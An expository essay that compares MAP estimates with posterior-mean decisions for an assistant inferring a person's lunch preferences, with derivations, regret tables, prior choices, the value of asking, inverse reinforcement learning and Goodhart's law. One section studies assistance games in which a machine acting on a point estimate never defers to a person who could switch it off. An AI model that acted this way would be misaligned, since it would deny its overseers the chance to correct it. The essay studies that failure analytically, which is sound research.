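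### What the difference can cost

*Derivation.* With $\alpha=1$, the mode is the list of observed frequencies $f_y=n_y/n$, and the mean is

$$\frac{n_y+1}{n+K}=\frac{n}{n+K}\,f_y+\frac{K}{n+K}\cdot\frac1K.$$

The posterior mean is thus a weighted average of the observed frequencies and the uniform list, in which every outcome has probability $1/K$. The uniform list has weight $K/(n+K)$. Subtracting the mean from the mode and summing the absolute differences gives

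$$\sum_y|\text{mode}_y-\text{mean}_y|=\frac{K}{n+K}\sum_y\left|f_y-\frac1K\right|\le\frac{2K}{n+K},$$

because the $\ell_1$ distance between two distributions never exceeds 2. For the lunches the bound is 0.67 and the actual difference is 0.2.

The same quantity limits how much worse the MAP decision can be than the posterior decision, on average over the posterior. Write $m$ for the posterior mean, $a_B$ for the posterior decision and $a_M$ for the MAP decision. The extra expected regret of the MAP decision is $U(a_B,m)-U(a_M,m)$, which is the regret of acting on the mode when the truth is $m$. If payoffs are between 0 and 1, this regret is at most the $\ell_1$ distance between the mode and $m$, which is at most $2K/(n+K)$.

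Linearity allows a bound half as large. Writing $\bar u$ for the uniform list, the extra expected regret equals

$$\frac{n}{n+K}\big[U(a_B,f)-U(a_M,f)\big]+\frac{K}{n+K}\big[U(a_B,\bar u)-U(a_M,\bar u)\big].$$

The first bracket is never positive, because $a_M$ is the best action under the observed frequencies. The second is at most 1, so the extra expected regret is at most $K/(n+K)$. In the meal-plan problem, the formula gives $\tfrac23(0.95-1)+\tfrac13(0.95-0.8)=\tfrac1{60}$, which matches the earlier direct calculation.

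The second bracket measures the difference in how well the two actions serve someone who picks at random. If every action serves such a person equally well, the bracket is zero and the rules agree at any sample size. This holds for guessing the next pick, where each guess is right for exactly one outcome, and for the canteen with paired dishes, where every stock list holds half the dishes. In other problems the rules can differ, but once $n$ is well above $K$ the difference is smaller than the canteen problem's lower bound of order $\sqrt{K/n}$. The numbers below are for 1,000 outcomes.

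| Choices $n$ | Most the MAP decision can lose by, $K/(n+K)$ | General regret bound, $\sqrt{(K-1)/n}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | above 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.091 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 0.0099 | 0.10 |

The general bound in the last column applies to the MAP decision, and the posterior decision's bound has the same order once $n$ is at least $K$.

When $n$ is near or below $K$, the expected regret of the two rules can differ by a constant. Suppose a person has picked the same dish 1,000 times from a menu of 1,000. The MAP estimate gives that dish probability 1, and the posterior mean gives it about 0.50. The assistant can choose a standing order for the dish, worth 1 if the person wants it and 0 otherwise, or a voucher worth 0.99 either way. The MAP decision is the standing order, and the posterior decision is the voucher. Under the posterior, the standing order has extra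 expected regret of 0.49, almost the full $K/(n+K)$. Most people would still choose the standing order, and they would be right, which is a reason to be wary of the uniform prior on long menus.

### A dish the person has never picked

In the lunch problem, suppose the assistant can order from a cheaper caterer that has no fish. The order is worth 1 unless the person would have picked fish that day, in which case it is worth −50. Not ordering is worth 0. The choice data are the same ten lunches, with no fish among them.

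The MAP estimate gives fish probability 0, so the order appears to be worth 1 and the MAP decision is to place it. The posterior mean gives fish probability $1/15$, so the expected payoff of ordering is

$$\frac{14}{15}\times 1-\frac{1}{15}\times 50=-2.4,$$

and the posterior decision is to leave it. Ordering is worthwhile only if the person wants fish less than one day in 51. A fishless record brings the posterior mean below that level after 47 lunches. Under the MAP rule a single lunch without fish is enough, and it would still be enough if the penalty were 50,000. The MAP rule also never leaves a reason to ask the person first, since an estimate of zero leaves nothing to find out.

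The MAP rule had the lower maximum regret in the meal-plan problem, but here both its maximum and its average regret are higher than those of the posterior decision. *Derivation.* With ten lunches, the posterior decision is never to order, so its maximum regret is 1, for a person who never wants fish. The MAP decision is to order only after ten fishless lunches, so above the threshold its expected regret is $(1-p_5)^{10}(51p_5-1)$. This peaks at about 1.44, for someone who wants fish on 11% of days. Averaged over the uniform prior, the regret of never ordering is about 0.04. The MAP rule adds 2.4 on average in the $2/7$ of cases where the record has no fish, which brings its average regret to about 0.72.

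| Rule, fishless caterer | Bayes regret | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|
| MAP decision | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| Posterior decision | 0.04 | 1.00 |

Both estimates assume that fish was on offer every day. Çapan, Gündoğdu and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Choice Model for Eliminating Feedback Loops*, point out that the Dirichlet model wrongly counts each choice as evidence against options the person never saw. A recommender system that makes this error will keep hiding the options it has already hidden. Their alternative assumes that people choose from a limited menu in proportion to their overall preferences, and it leaves the probability of a never-offered option at its prior value. If the person had never been offered fish, its posterior mean would stay at $1/5$, and the fishless order would be worth $-9.2$. There would be no unique MAP estimate of $p_5$, because with a uniform prior the data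 don't constrain $p_5$, and the highest density is the same for every value of $p_5$ below 1.

### A thousand dishes and five favourites

A person chooses from a menu of $K=1{,}000$ dishes and, over $n=100$ lunches, picks only the same five. The MAP estimate puts all the probability on those five, in the observed proportions. The posterior mean gives each of the other 995 dishes $1/1100$, so the probability that the person's next lunch is a dish they have never picked is $995/1100$, or about 90%.

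The canteen can offer either a short menu of the five dishes or a rotating menu of the other 995. The payoff is 1 if the menu includes the dish the person wants. The posterior decision is the rotating menu, which has an apparent payoff of 0.90. If the person wants only the five dishes, the rotating menu has a regret of 1, the largest possible, while the MAP decision, the short menu, has a regret of 0.

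The averaging is correct, but the prior is the problem. Under the uniform prior, a given dish goes unpicked in 100 lunches with probability $999/1099$, so the expected number of different dishes in the record is $1000\times100/1099\approx 91$. The probability of five or fewer different dishes is below $10^{-120}$. On a long menu, a uniform prior therefore amounts to near certainty that people hardly ever repeat a dish, even though it looks like an admission of ignorance.

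Statisticians know this problem from sparse tables, in which most cells are empty. *Overall Objective Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2015) considers a table of 1,000 cells with three observations, two in one cell and one in another. Under the Jeffreys prior, a standard default that sets $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the two cells that hold all the data get a total posterior probability of 0.008. The paper calls the uniform prior "even worse". Its rough recommendation is $\alpha=1/K$, which makes the imaginary picks add up to one however long the list is. The two cells then get about 0.5 and 0.25.

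The length of the list matters because the analyst decides what counts as a separate outcome. *Covariant priors and model uncertainty* (2015) notes, for the Jeffreys prior, that an analyst can always add outcomes that nobody has picked, and that each addition lowers the expected frequencies of the rest. Splitting fish into salmon, cod and tuna raises $K$ from 5 to 7. With $\alpha=1$, the posterior mean for fish of any kind then rises from $1/15$ to $3/17$, while the MAP estimate stays at zero.

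### Can one prior handle both cases?

Setting $\alpha=1/K$ corrects the posterior decision on the long menu but reverses the one about the caterer. With $\alpha=1/5$, the posterior mean for fish is $0.2/11\approx 0.018$, just below $1/51$, so the posterior decision is now to order.

Hutter (2013), in *Sparse Adaptive Dirichlet-Multinomial-like Processes*, considers all the usual fixed values problematic for long lists and uses the data to set the total number of imaginary picks. If the person has picked $k$ different outcomes in $n$ choices, the total is $k/\big(2\ln\frac{n+1}{k}\big)$. Four different dishes in ten lunches give a total of about 2.0, and five in a hundred give about 0.8. The idea is that someone who has kept trying new things will probably try more.

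| Prior parameter | Probability of fish after ten lunches | Value of the fishless order | Share of the 995 unpicked dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=1$ | 0.067 | −2.40 | 90% |
| $\alpha=1/2$ | 0.040 | −1.04 | 83% |
| $\alpha=1/K$ | 0.018 | +0.07 | 1.0% |
| Hutter's adaptive value | 0.033 | −0.68 | 0.8% |
| $\alpha=0$ (observed frequencies) | 0 | +1.00 | 0% |

The last row is also the MAP estimate under a uniform prior. Of the five settings, only the adaptive one leads to both declining the risky order and identifying the person with five favourites. That is encouraging, but two examples are weak evidence, and Hutter derived the formula to shorten the code for a sequence of symbols, not to lower regret. The theorem that makes the posterior decision optimal also doesn't cover a prior that changes with the data. A more orthodox approach, which Berger and colleagues also develop, is to give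 $\alpha$ its own prior and average over it as well.

There may be no good automatic prior when data are very scarce. *Comment on Article by Berger, Bernardo, and Sun* (2015) agrees that each cell should start with a negligible weight compared with the data, but it calls the search for a good automatic prior "hopeless" with three observations and about 1,000 parameters. The prior then has to come from some knowledge of how people choose lunch.

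### The MAP estimate depends on the coordinates

We can describe a person by *log-odds* instead of probabilities, where $\phi_y=\ln(p_y/p_K)$ for $y=1,\dots,K-1$. In the noisy-choice model with $\alpha=1$, where $\alpha$ has its earlier meaning of choice noise, $\phi_y$ is the difference in utility between outcome $y$ and outcome $K$. The two descriptions contain the same information but have different MAP estimates.

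A density measures probability per unit of length, area or volume, so it changes when a change of coordinates stretches the space. On the log-odds scale, the step from a probability of 0.001 to 0.01 is about as long as the step from 0.01 to 0.1. The region near zero, where the MAP estimate for fish lies, becomes infinitely long, so the density there falls.

*Derivation.* The change from probabilities to log-odds multiplies the density by the determinant of the matrix of derivatives $\partial p_i/\partial\phi_j=p_i(\mathbb 1[i=j]-p_j)$. This determinant is $\prod_y p_y$, taken over all $K$ outcomes. With prior parameter $\alpha$, the posterior density in log-odds is therefore proportional to

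$$\prod_y p_y^{\,n_y+\alpha-1}\times\prod_y p_y=\prod_y p_y^{\,n_y+\alpha}.$$

A product of this form is largest when each $p_y$ is proportional to its exponent, which gives

$$p_y=\frac{n_y+\alpha}{n+K\alpha}.$$

The MAP estimate computed in log-odds equals the posterior mean. An assistant that used it would buy the five-dish plan, refuse the fishless order and misjudge the person with five favourites, just like an assistant that follows the posterior decision. The estimate also exists for every positive $\alpha$, including values for which the mode in probabilities does not exist.

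MacKay's *Choice of Basis for Laplace Approximation* (1998) compares the same two coordinate systems and shows that log-odds (the "softmax" basis) can improve on the traditional choice. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) explains, for machine learning in general, that a nonlinear change of parameters leaves the probabilistic model unchanged but adds a term that varies with the parameters to the quantity that MAP estimation maximises. When the candidate accounts form a countable list, each has a probability instead of a density, so the MAP estimate does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

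The most probable account depends on the units partly because of the loss function that the mode minimises. *On Reparameterization Invariant Bayesian Point Estimates and Credible Regions* (2021) lists the standard pairings: the mean minimises expected squared error, the median absolute error, and the mode zero-one loss, under which every miss is equally bad. But on a continuum every guess misses with probability 1, so *A Hierarchical Bayesian Framework for Constructing Sparsity-inducing Priors* (2010) describes MAP estimates as a limit of Bayes estimators under this loss. The limit can be thought of as counting a guess as a hit if it falls within a tiny distance of the truth, and when a probability is near zero, a tiny change in it can be a large change in log-odds.

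Posterior means have a similar weakness, as *Relative belief inferences from decision theory* (2024) points out, because averaging log-odds and converting back to a probability gives a different result from averaging the probabilities directly. For the lunches, the first method gives fish a probability of 0.044, while the ordinary posterior mean is 0.067. The posterior decision is unaffected because it averages payoffs, and an action's payoff for a given person is the same in any coordinates.

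The MAP estimate can be repaired so that it no longer depends on coordinates. The 2010 paper divides the posterior density by the square root of the determinant of the *Fisher information*, a matrix that measures how sharply the data can distinguish neighbouring accounts. *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) uses the geometry of the parameter space to get an invariant estimate. We can derive the repaired estimate for choice distributions. The determinant is $\prod_y p_y^{-1}$, so the estimate maximises $\prod_y p_y^{\,n_y+\alpha-1/2}$. With $\alpha=1$ it adds half a pick to each count, midway between the two estimates compared so far.

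| Estimate from the ten lunches, uniform prior | Probability of fish | Meal plan | Fishless order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP in probabilities | 0 | Four dishes | Yes |
| Invariant MAP | 0.040 | Four dishes | No |
| Mean log-odds, converted back | 0.044 | Four dishes | No |
| Posterior mean, and MAP in log-odds | 0.067 | Five dishes | No |

The invariant estimate still leads to the wrong meal plan, judged by expected payoff. Invariance to the choice of coordinates is reasonable to want, but it is unrelated to the payoffs. The exact match between the log-odds mode and the posterior mean is a special property of the Dirichlet family, and one should not expect it with a Gaussian prior on utilities.

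### Agreement in large samples

For a fixed outcome set, more data eventually makes the choice of coordinates, and usually the choice of rule, irrelevant. The general result is the *Bernstein–von Mises theorem*. In the form that Boucheron and Gassiat (2008), in *A Bernstein-Von Mises Theorem for discrete probability distributions*, give for a fixed number of outcomes, it concerns independent choices from a true distribution $p$. As $n$ grows, the posterior approaches a Gaussian distribution centred on the observed frequencies, with covariance matrix

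$$\frac1n\big(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^{\mathsf T}\big).$$

The posterior approaches a Gaussian in total variation distance, so the probabilities of all regions converge uniformly. The theorem assumes that every true probability is positive and that the prior density is smooth and positive around the truth. The mean and mode of a Gaussian coincide, and any smooth change of coordinates is nearly linear on the small scale of a concentrated posterior.

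The exact formulas for the Dirichlet posterior locate its peak, which convergence of the probabilities of regions alone would not do. The gap between mode and mean shrinks like $1/n$, while the posterior's spread shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. After 1,000 lunches from the five dishes, with curry on 40% of days, the two estimates for curry differ by 0.001 and the posterior standard deviation is about 0.015. If one action is strictly best for the person, both rules will end up choosing it.

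It is less clear how much data the theorem needs when the outcome set is large. Boucheron and Gassiat's condition is that $K^3/(n\,p_{\min})$ becomes small, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest true probability. *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem* (Katsevich, 2023) reduces the exponent from 3 to 2. Since $p_{\min}$ is at most $1/K$, even the improved condition requires $n$ to be large compared with $K^3$, which is a billion for 1,000 outcomes. Katsevich leaves open whether this much data is necessary.

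This is far more than the decisions need. The theorem describes the shape of the whole posterior in $K-1$ dimensions, but a linear payoff depends only on the mean, which is close to the mode once $n$ is well above $K$. Models with a few features need less data for both. For logistic regression, which includes Bradley–Terry comparisons between options with known features, Katsevich shows that it is enough for $n$ to be large compared with the square of the number of features, if the features are Gaussian and the true weights are bounded.

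If a person never wants fish, the condition that every true probability is positive fails. After $n$ fishless lunches, the posterior for $p_5$ has its mode at 0, and its mean and standard deviation are both close to $1/n$. The mode therefore stays about one standard deviation below the mean however large $n$ is, and the posterior for $p_5$ never looks Gaussian. For any fixed payoffs, the MAP and posterior decisions still eventually agree. This takes 47 lunches in the caterer example, and would take 997 if the penalty were 1,000 instead of 50. On the long menu, the 995 dishes that the person never picks together have more than 5% of the probability under the posterior mean until the record reaches about 18,900 lunches.

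## Which payoffs make the MAP decision worse

The lunch examples mixed the effect of the payoffs with the effect of the gap between mode and mean. We can study the payoffs alone by considering a person for whom only a few separate accounts of their preferences remain, because the choice of coordinates then no longer matters.

Suppose an assistant orders lunch for someone who often picks curry, and three explanations remain. The person likes spice (probability 0.4), wants something cheap (0.3) or is in a hurry (0.3). The assistant can order from a curry house, a canteen or a noodle bar. Each place suits exactly one explanation, with a payoff of 1 if that explanation is true and 0 otherwise.

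The curry house has an expected payoff of 0.4 and the other two have 0.3, so the MAP and posterior decisions are both to order from the curry house, with an expected regret of 0.6. The assistant gains nothing here from knowing the whole posterior instead of just the most probable account.

### When only the right answer pays

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, calls reward functions like these mutually exclusive, because each is zero wherever another is positive. He argues that if all of them are equally easy to satisfy, it is optimal to pursue the most probable one, even if it is only slightly more probable than the others.

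*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) proves the same point for a system that must label each incoming question, either by guessing or by paying an expert for the right label. Given the data, no guess is more likely to be right than the most probable label. The system gets no feedback on its guesses, so changing a guess doesn't affect what it knows in later rounds. When the system guesses, choosing the most probable label therefore minimises Bayes regret.

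The proof concerns the most probable label, which Réveillard and colleagues find by adding up the probabilities of all the accounts under which a label is correct. This label can differ from the one that goes with the most probable account when two accounts share a best action. If a sandwich van is both cheap and quick, it has a payoff of 1 under two of the three accounts, and its expected payoff is 0.6. The most probable account is still spice, so the MAP decision is still the curry house, which has an expected payoff of 0.4.

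The stakes also have to be equal. If a quick lunch were worth three times as much to a hurried person as a spicy one is to a spice lover, the noodle bar's expected payoff would be 0.9, and the posterior decision would switch to it. The MAP decision would not change, because it does not depend on the payoffs under the other two accounts.

For a continuous parameter, the corresponding defence of the MAP estimate is that it is the limit of Bayes estimates under zero-one loss as the margin for a correct guess shrinks to zero. Bassett and Deride (2016), in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators*, show that this can fail even for a continuous density with a single highest point. Their density has a sharp peak at zero and an infinite sequence of flat-topped bumps further out, each narrower than the last and closer to the peak's height. Because the density falls quickly on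 both sides of the peak, a small window there contains less probability than a window of the same width on a suitable bump. As the window shrinks, the best guess moves outwards from bump to bump and never approaches the peak. Bassett and Deride also give a condition on the density that restores the limit. The example applies mainly to posteriors over utilities, since probabilities are bounded and a posterior over choice distributions cannot have bumps arbitrarily far out.

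### A compromise

Now a food hall opens that is fairly spicy, fairly cheap and fairly quick. Its payoff is 0.7 under every account. The last row of the table is another option, discussed below.

| Action | Spice (0.4) | Price (0.3) | Speed (0.3) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry house | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Canteen | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Noodle bar | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Food hall | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
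| Ask, then order | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The posterior decision is now the food hall. The MAP decision is still the curry house, which would have a payoff of 1 if the spice account were true, and its expected payoff is still 0.4. Acting on the most probable account therefore gives an expected payoff 0.3 lower than the food hall's.

*Derivation.* Let $w$ be the probability of the most probable account of the person's preferences, and let $c$ be the payoff of a compromise that is equally good under every account. The MAP and posterior decisions agree if $w\ge c$. Otherwise the MAP decision's expected payoff is lower by $c-w$. With $M$ accounts, $w$ can be as low as $1/M$, so the loss can be close to $1-1/M$ when $c$ is close to 1.

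Averaging favours a compromise only when the compromise has the highest expected payoff. One example in the discussion of *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), an essay by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, is a machine that gives equal probability to its designers wanting paperclips and wanting staples. It could make an object that serves as both, but if that object needs much more material than either, the machine does better in expectation by making only paperclips or only staples. Similarly, if the food hall's payoff were only 0.35, the posterior decision would again be the curry house.

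A compromise can also arise without a new option if returns diminish. Suppose the assistant plans 34 lunches at once, using only the three specialised places. If the payoff is the share of lunches that suit the person, both rules order all 34 from the curry house. If the payoff is instead the square root of that share, the first few suitable lunches add the most, which can favour splitting the order between places.

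*Derivation.* With shares $x_i$ and probabilities $w_i$, the expected payoff is $\sum_i w_i\sqrt{x_i}$. At the maximum, $w_i/\sqrt{x_i}$ is the same for every place, so each share is proportional to $w_i^2$. The squares are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09, so the best order is 16 lunches from the curry house and 9 from each of the other two places. Its expected payoff is $\sqrt{0.34}\approx 0.58$, compared with 0.4 for the MAP decision, which is still to order all 34 from the curry house.

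Armstrong traces part of people's fear of single-minded optimisers to this difference. People know that twice as much of one good thing doesn't make up for losing another, but they often state the machine's problem as if it did.

### Asking first

Finally, suppose the assistant can ask the person a question whose answer reveals the true account, and that asking reduces the payoff by 0.1. The assistant can then order from the right place, so asking gives a payoff of $1-0.1=0.9$ under every account.

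*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the amount by which a signal reduces expected loss when the decision maker uses it optimally. Here the answer raises the expected payoff from 0.7 to 1, so the question is worth asking if asking it lowers the payoff by less than 0.3. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026) proves that an answer has no value exactly when one action is best whatever the answer is. Before subtracting any payoff lost by asking, the value is never negative, because the decision maker can ignore the answer.

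By this lemma, a system that acts on the MAP estimate never asks, because the curry house is the best action under the only account it considers. Yet the answer would help this system more than one that averages, raising its expected payoff by 0.6, from 0.4 to 1. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* describes the value of information as an upper bound on the benefit to any decision rule, however flawed. The gain of 0.6 is consistent with that bound only if the benefit is measured from the best decision without the signal, which has an expected payoff of 0.7.

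*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a counterpart of the lemma for sequences of actions. If the policy that is optimal for the posterior mean reward has zero Bayes regret in every environment under consideration, then it is optimal for every reward function that the posterior still allows. Observing the person further could not then improve any decision in those environments.

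Answers are seldom perfect. *Derivation.* Suppose the person names the true account with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Whichever account they name then has a posterior probability above 0.7, so the assistant should follow the answer instead of using the food hall. It will be right 80% of the time. The question raises the expected payoff from 0.7 to 0.8, and this gain exactly equals the 0.1 penalty for asking.

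The labelling problem has the same structure, with much larger penalties. In their experiments, Réveillard and colleagues use a reward of 1 for a right guess, −10 for a wrong one and −1 for calling the expert. For a single question, calling the expert is better whenever the most probable label has a probability below $9/11\approx 0.82$. If that probability is 0.4, the most probable label is still the best guess, but its expected reward is −5.6, so the system should call the expert instead. Over many questions, it should call the expert somewhat more often than this threshold implies, because the answers also help with later questions.

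For questions that lie along a single dimension, Réveillard and colleagues prove that a cautious rule, which guesses only when earlier answers settle the label, has total regret of at most $2(\beta-\alpha)N\ln(T+1)$ over $T$ questions with $N$ labels. Here $\beta-\alpha$ is the difference in reward between a right guess and an expert call. With three labels, a thousand questions and the rewards above, the bound is about 83, compared with a regret of 2,000 for calling the expert every time. They also prove that no algorithm's worst-case regret can grow more slowly than $\ln T$.

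More data reduces the value of asking. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proves that with finitely many possible goals and a uniform prior, the probability that the MAP estimate is wrong falls exponentially with the number of observations. The rate for each pair of goals is their *Chernoff information*, a measure of how differently two goals lead a person to behave. *Derivation.* Suppose each of the three accounts predicts its own dish with probability 0.6 and each of the other two dishes with probability 0.2. The Chernoff information is then $-\ln(0.2+2\sqrt{0.12})\approx 0.113$ for every pair, and the MAP estimate is wrong with probability at most

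$$2e^{-0.113\,n}.$$

After 27 observed choices, the bound is below 0.1. From then on, going straight to the most probable place has lower expected regret than asking every time. If two accounts of the person's preferences predict the same choices, their Chernoff information is zero and observing more choices cannot distinguish them, so a direct question is still useful.

### Leaving the decision to the person

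A person can also correct an assistant by approving or stopping what it proposes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model this as an *assistance game*, in which a machine tries to maximise a person's utility, which only the person knows. The machine learns from a record of the person's preferences and then considers a new act. It can carry out the act, do nothing, or defer to the person, who either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The person can make mistakes, because random noise affects their comparison of the act with the status quo.

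| | Person never errs | Person sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| Machine has no uncertainty | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is never optimal |
| Machine is uncertain | Deferring is always optimal | Deferring is optimal if the machine is uncertain enough |

If deferring has any cost, a machine without uncertainty should never defer, even to a person who never errs.

*Derivation.* The lower right entry becomes clearer with a simplified version of the formula of Benavoli and colleagues. Let the new act beat the status quo by an amount with posterior mean $m>0$ and standard deviation $s$, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise that the person adds to each utility. Write $S=\sqrt{s^2+2\sigma^2}$, with $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ for the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Deferring is better than acting at once when

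$$\frac{s^2}{S}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac mS\right)>m\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac mS\right).$$

With $s=0$ the left side is zero and the right side is positive, so deferring always looks like a loss. For $m=1$ and $\sigma=1$, the apparent loss is 0.24. With $s=2$ and the same best guess, deferring gains 0.26. The two sides are equal at $s\approx 1.3$, so the assistant should defer when its uncertainty is somewhat larger than the advantage it expects.

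In the theorem, a machine without uncertainty has the person's true utility function, so it is right not to defer to someone who errs. A machine that acts on a MAP estimate also doesn't defer, even though its estimate may be wrong.

Benavoli and colleagues checked this in 1,000 simulations. In each one, they drew a random utility function, generated 30 noisy preferences from it and had the machine choose between acting, doing nothing and deferring. They compared the MAP estimate with three versions of the posterior: the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian approximation called expectation propagation, and an asymmetric posterior that they sampled without a Gaussian approximation. The machine never deferred when it used the MAP estimate, as the theorem implies. It sometimes deferred when it used each of the three posteriors, and its decisions differed little among them.

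The Laplace version is the most informative because it is centred on the MAP estimate. Both machines therefore use the same estimate of the person's preferences, and they differ only in that the Laplace machine also estimates its error, which was enough to make it defer. The simulations recorded how often the machine chose each action, but not how much value it lost by refusing to defer.

### The dispute in inverse reinforcement learning

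Researchers who infer reward functions from behaviour have argued for both rules. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the posterior mean reward. They point out that the posterior often has several peaks, and that the highest of them may represent it poorly. Their main argument is the theorem that supports the posterior decision for sequences of actions: the policy that is optimal for the mean reward has the lowest Bayes regret. The reason is that the long-run values of a fixed policy $\pi$ are linear in the rewards:

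$$V^\pi(R)=(I-\gamma T^\pi)^{-1}R,$$

where $R$ lists the reward of each state, $T^\pi$ holds the transition probabilities under the policy, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. The result therefore holds for the expected shortfall from every starting state.

Ramachandran and Amir also claim, going slightly beyond this proof, that the policy minimises the expected size of the whole list of shortfalls, whether size means the sum, the Euclidean length or the largest entry. *Derivation.* The claim holds for the sum but can fail for the other two. One counterexample has two starting states, each with three actions. The safe action always falls short of the best by 1. The risky action falls short by 1.9 in one state and 0 in the other, with both arrangements equally likely. The third action is best in the state where the risky action falls short, and falls short by 2.5 in the other. The risky action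 has the lowest average shortfall in each state, 0.95, so it is optimal for the mean reward. But its largest shortfall is always 1.9, compared with 1 for the safe action, and its Euclidean length is 1.9, compared with 1.41. The theorem still holds for regret from a given starting point, which is the usual concern.

Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prefer the MAP estimate to the posterior mean. They object that the mean averages over many reward functions that are inconsistent with what the expert did, so the resulting policy may differ from the expert's. In their example, there are five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other jumps back to the leftmost state. The reward is 0.1 in the leftmost state, 1 in the rightmost and 0 in the rest. The expert always tries to move right, which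 is optimal. The best policy under the posterior mean reward is to stay in the leftmost state once there, while the MAP reward leads to the expert's policy.

The posterior decision to stay in the leftmost state loses more than half the value of moving right. We derive this using a discount factor of 0.9 and assuming that a step off either end leaves the agent in place. Moving right is then worth about 2.14, while staying is worth 1.00.

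In the lunch example, a spice lover would go to the curry house, a thrifty person to the canteen and a hurried one to the noodle bar. None of them would pick the food hall, which is the posterior decision, yet it has half the expected regret of the MAP decision. The two sides differ because Choi and Kim want a reward function that reproduces the expert's behaviour, while Ramachandran and Amir want a policy that loses little value when the reward function is uncertain. Someone who wants to imitate or explain an expert therefore has reason to use the MAP estimate, but acting on the person's behalf is usually a reason to average over the possible reward functions.

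This doesn't fully answer the chain example, where the posterior decision also loses value. But that loss comes more from the model of choice than from the averaging. *Derivation.* The reward functions that make a given policy optimal are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, as Choi and Kim show. In the chain, the leftmost reward must be below about 0.26 times the rightmost. Any average of reward functions that satisfy these inequalities also satisfies them, so if the posterior contained only reward functions consistent with the expert, its mean would be consistent too. The mean is inconsistent because the noisy-choice model also gives weight to reward functions under which the expert made mistakes. This improves decisions on average if experts make mistakes at the assumed rate, but the expert in this example never makes any.

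Choi and Kim also ran experiments in grid worlds, with ten training sets of ten trajectories each. The numbers below are the value lost under the true reward function, so lower is better. They drew the true rewards from the Gaussian prior.

| Grid and number of reward weights | Mean, uniform prior | MAP, uniform prior | Mean, Gaussian prior | MAP, Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24×24, 36 weights | 1.38 | 0.13 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
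| 24×24, 144 weights | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 32×32, 64 weights | 0.35 | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 32×32, 256 weights | 2.24 | 1.34 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The MAP estimate lost less value in seven of the eight comparisons. Choi and Kim write that it was consistently better in both lost value and distance from the true weights, but in their own figures, the MAP weights were further from the true weights in all four cases with the uniform prior.

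The results with the true prior seem to contradict the theorem, but several things could explain this. The expert in the data acted optimally, while the model assumed noisy choices. The posterior mean came from a sampling algorithm that took much longer to converge than the MAP search, and there are no results for it on the largest problems. The results also rest on only ten training sets. In the smallest problem, the posterior mean did worse with the true prior than with the uniform one, which suggests that sampling error played a part. The experiments are weak evidence against averaging itself, but they do give good evidence that a MAP estimate can be the better practical choice when the posterior is hard to compute.

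A simulated car race in the same paper shows how a small difference between estimates can change behaviour. One expert drove fast, with a true weight of 0.10 on high speed relative to 1 for reaching the goal. Both methods overestimated this weight, at 0.32 for the posterior mean and 0.29 for the MAP estimate. The expert reached the goal in about 20 steps, the MAP policy in 25 and the posterior-mean policy in 33. The posterior-mean policy took longest because it stayed on the track to keep driving fast. For a slow expert, both methods recovered the right policy.

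Ramachandran and Amir's method performed better in their experiments, but those experiments do not isolate the effect of averaging either. They compared the posterior mean under a uniform prior with an older algorithm by Ng and Russell. They prove that this algorithm returns a MAP estimate under a Laplacian prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known. The comparison therefore changed both the prior and the type of estimate.

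### Overestimating the winner

With the food hall on the list, the MAP decision has an apparent payoff of 1 but an expected payoff of 0.4. For the posterior decision, both are 0.7. Such a shortfall is common when somebody picks the best-looking option from a list. Alignment researchers call it *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once someone optimises it.

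The *AISC team report* (2023), from a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, describes the version of the law that requires only random error. In this version, each action's score is its true payoff plus an error that is zero on average. The score of any action fixed in advance is therefore right on average. But the action with the highest score probably ranks first partly because of a favourable error, so its score is too high on average.

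On average over the data, the posterior expected payoff of the chosen action equals its true payoff, however many actions were on the list. To derive this, let $m(a)=E[V(a)\mid D]$ be the expected true payoff of action $a$ given the data. Any rule that picks an action $\hat a$ from the data satisfies $E[V(\hat a)\mid D]=m(\hat a)$, because the data determine $\hat a$. Averaging both sides over the data gives the result.

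Is it the prior or the averaging that removes the error? The Gaussian case in Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, can separate them. If a payoff has a Gaussian prior with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, and $n$ scores with error variance 1 average $\bar y$, the posterior is Gaussian with mean

$$\frac{\mu/\tau^2+n\bar y}{1/\tau^2+n}.$$

For a Gaussian this is also the MAP estimate, and it lies between the observed average and the prior mean.

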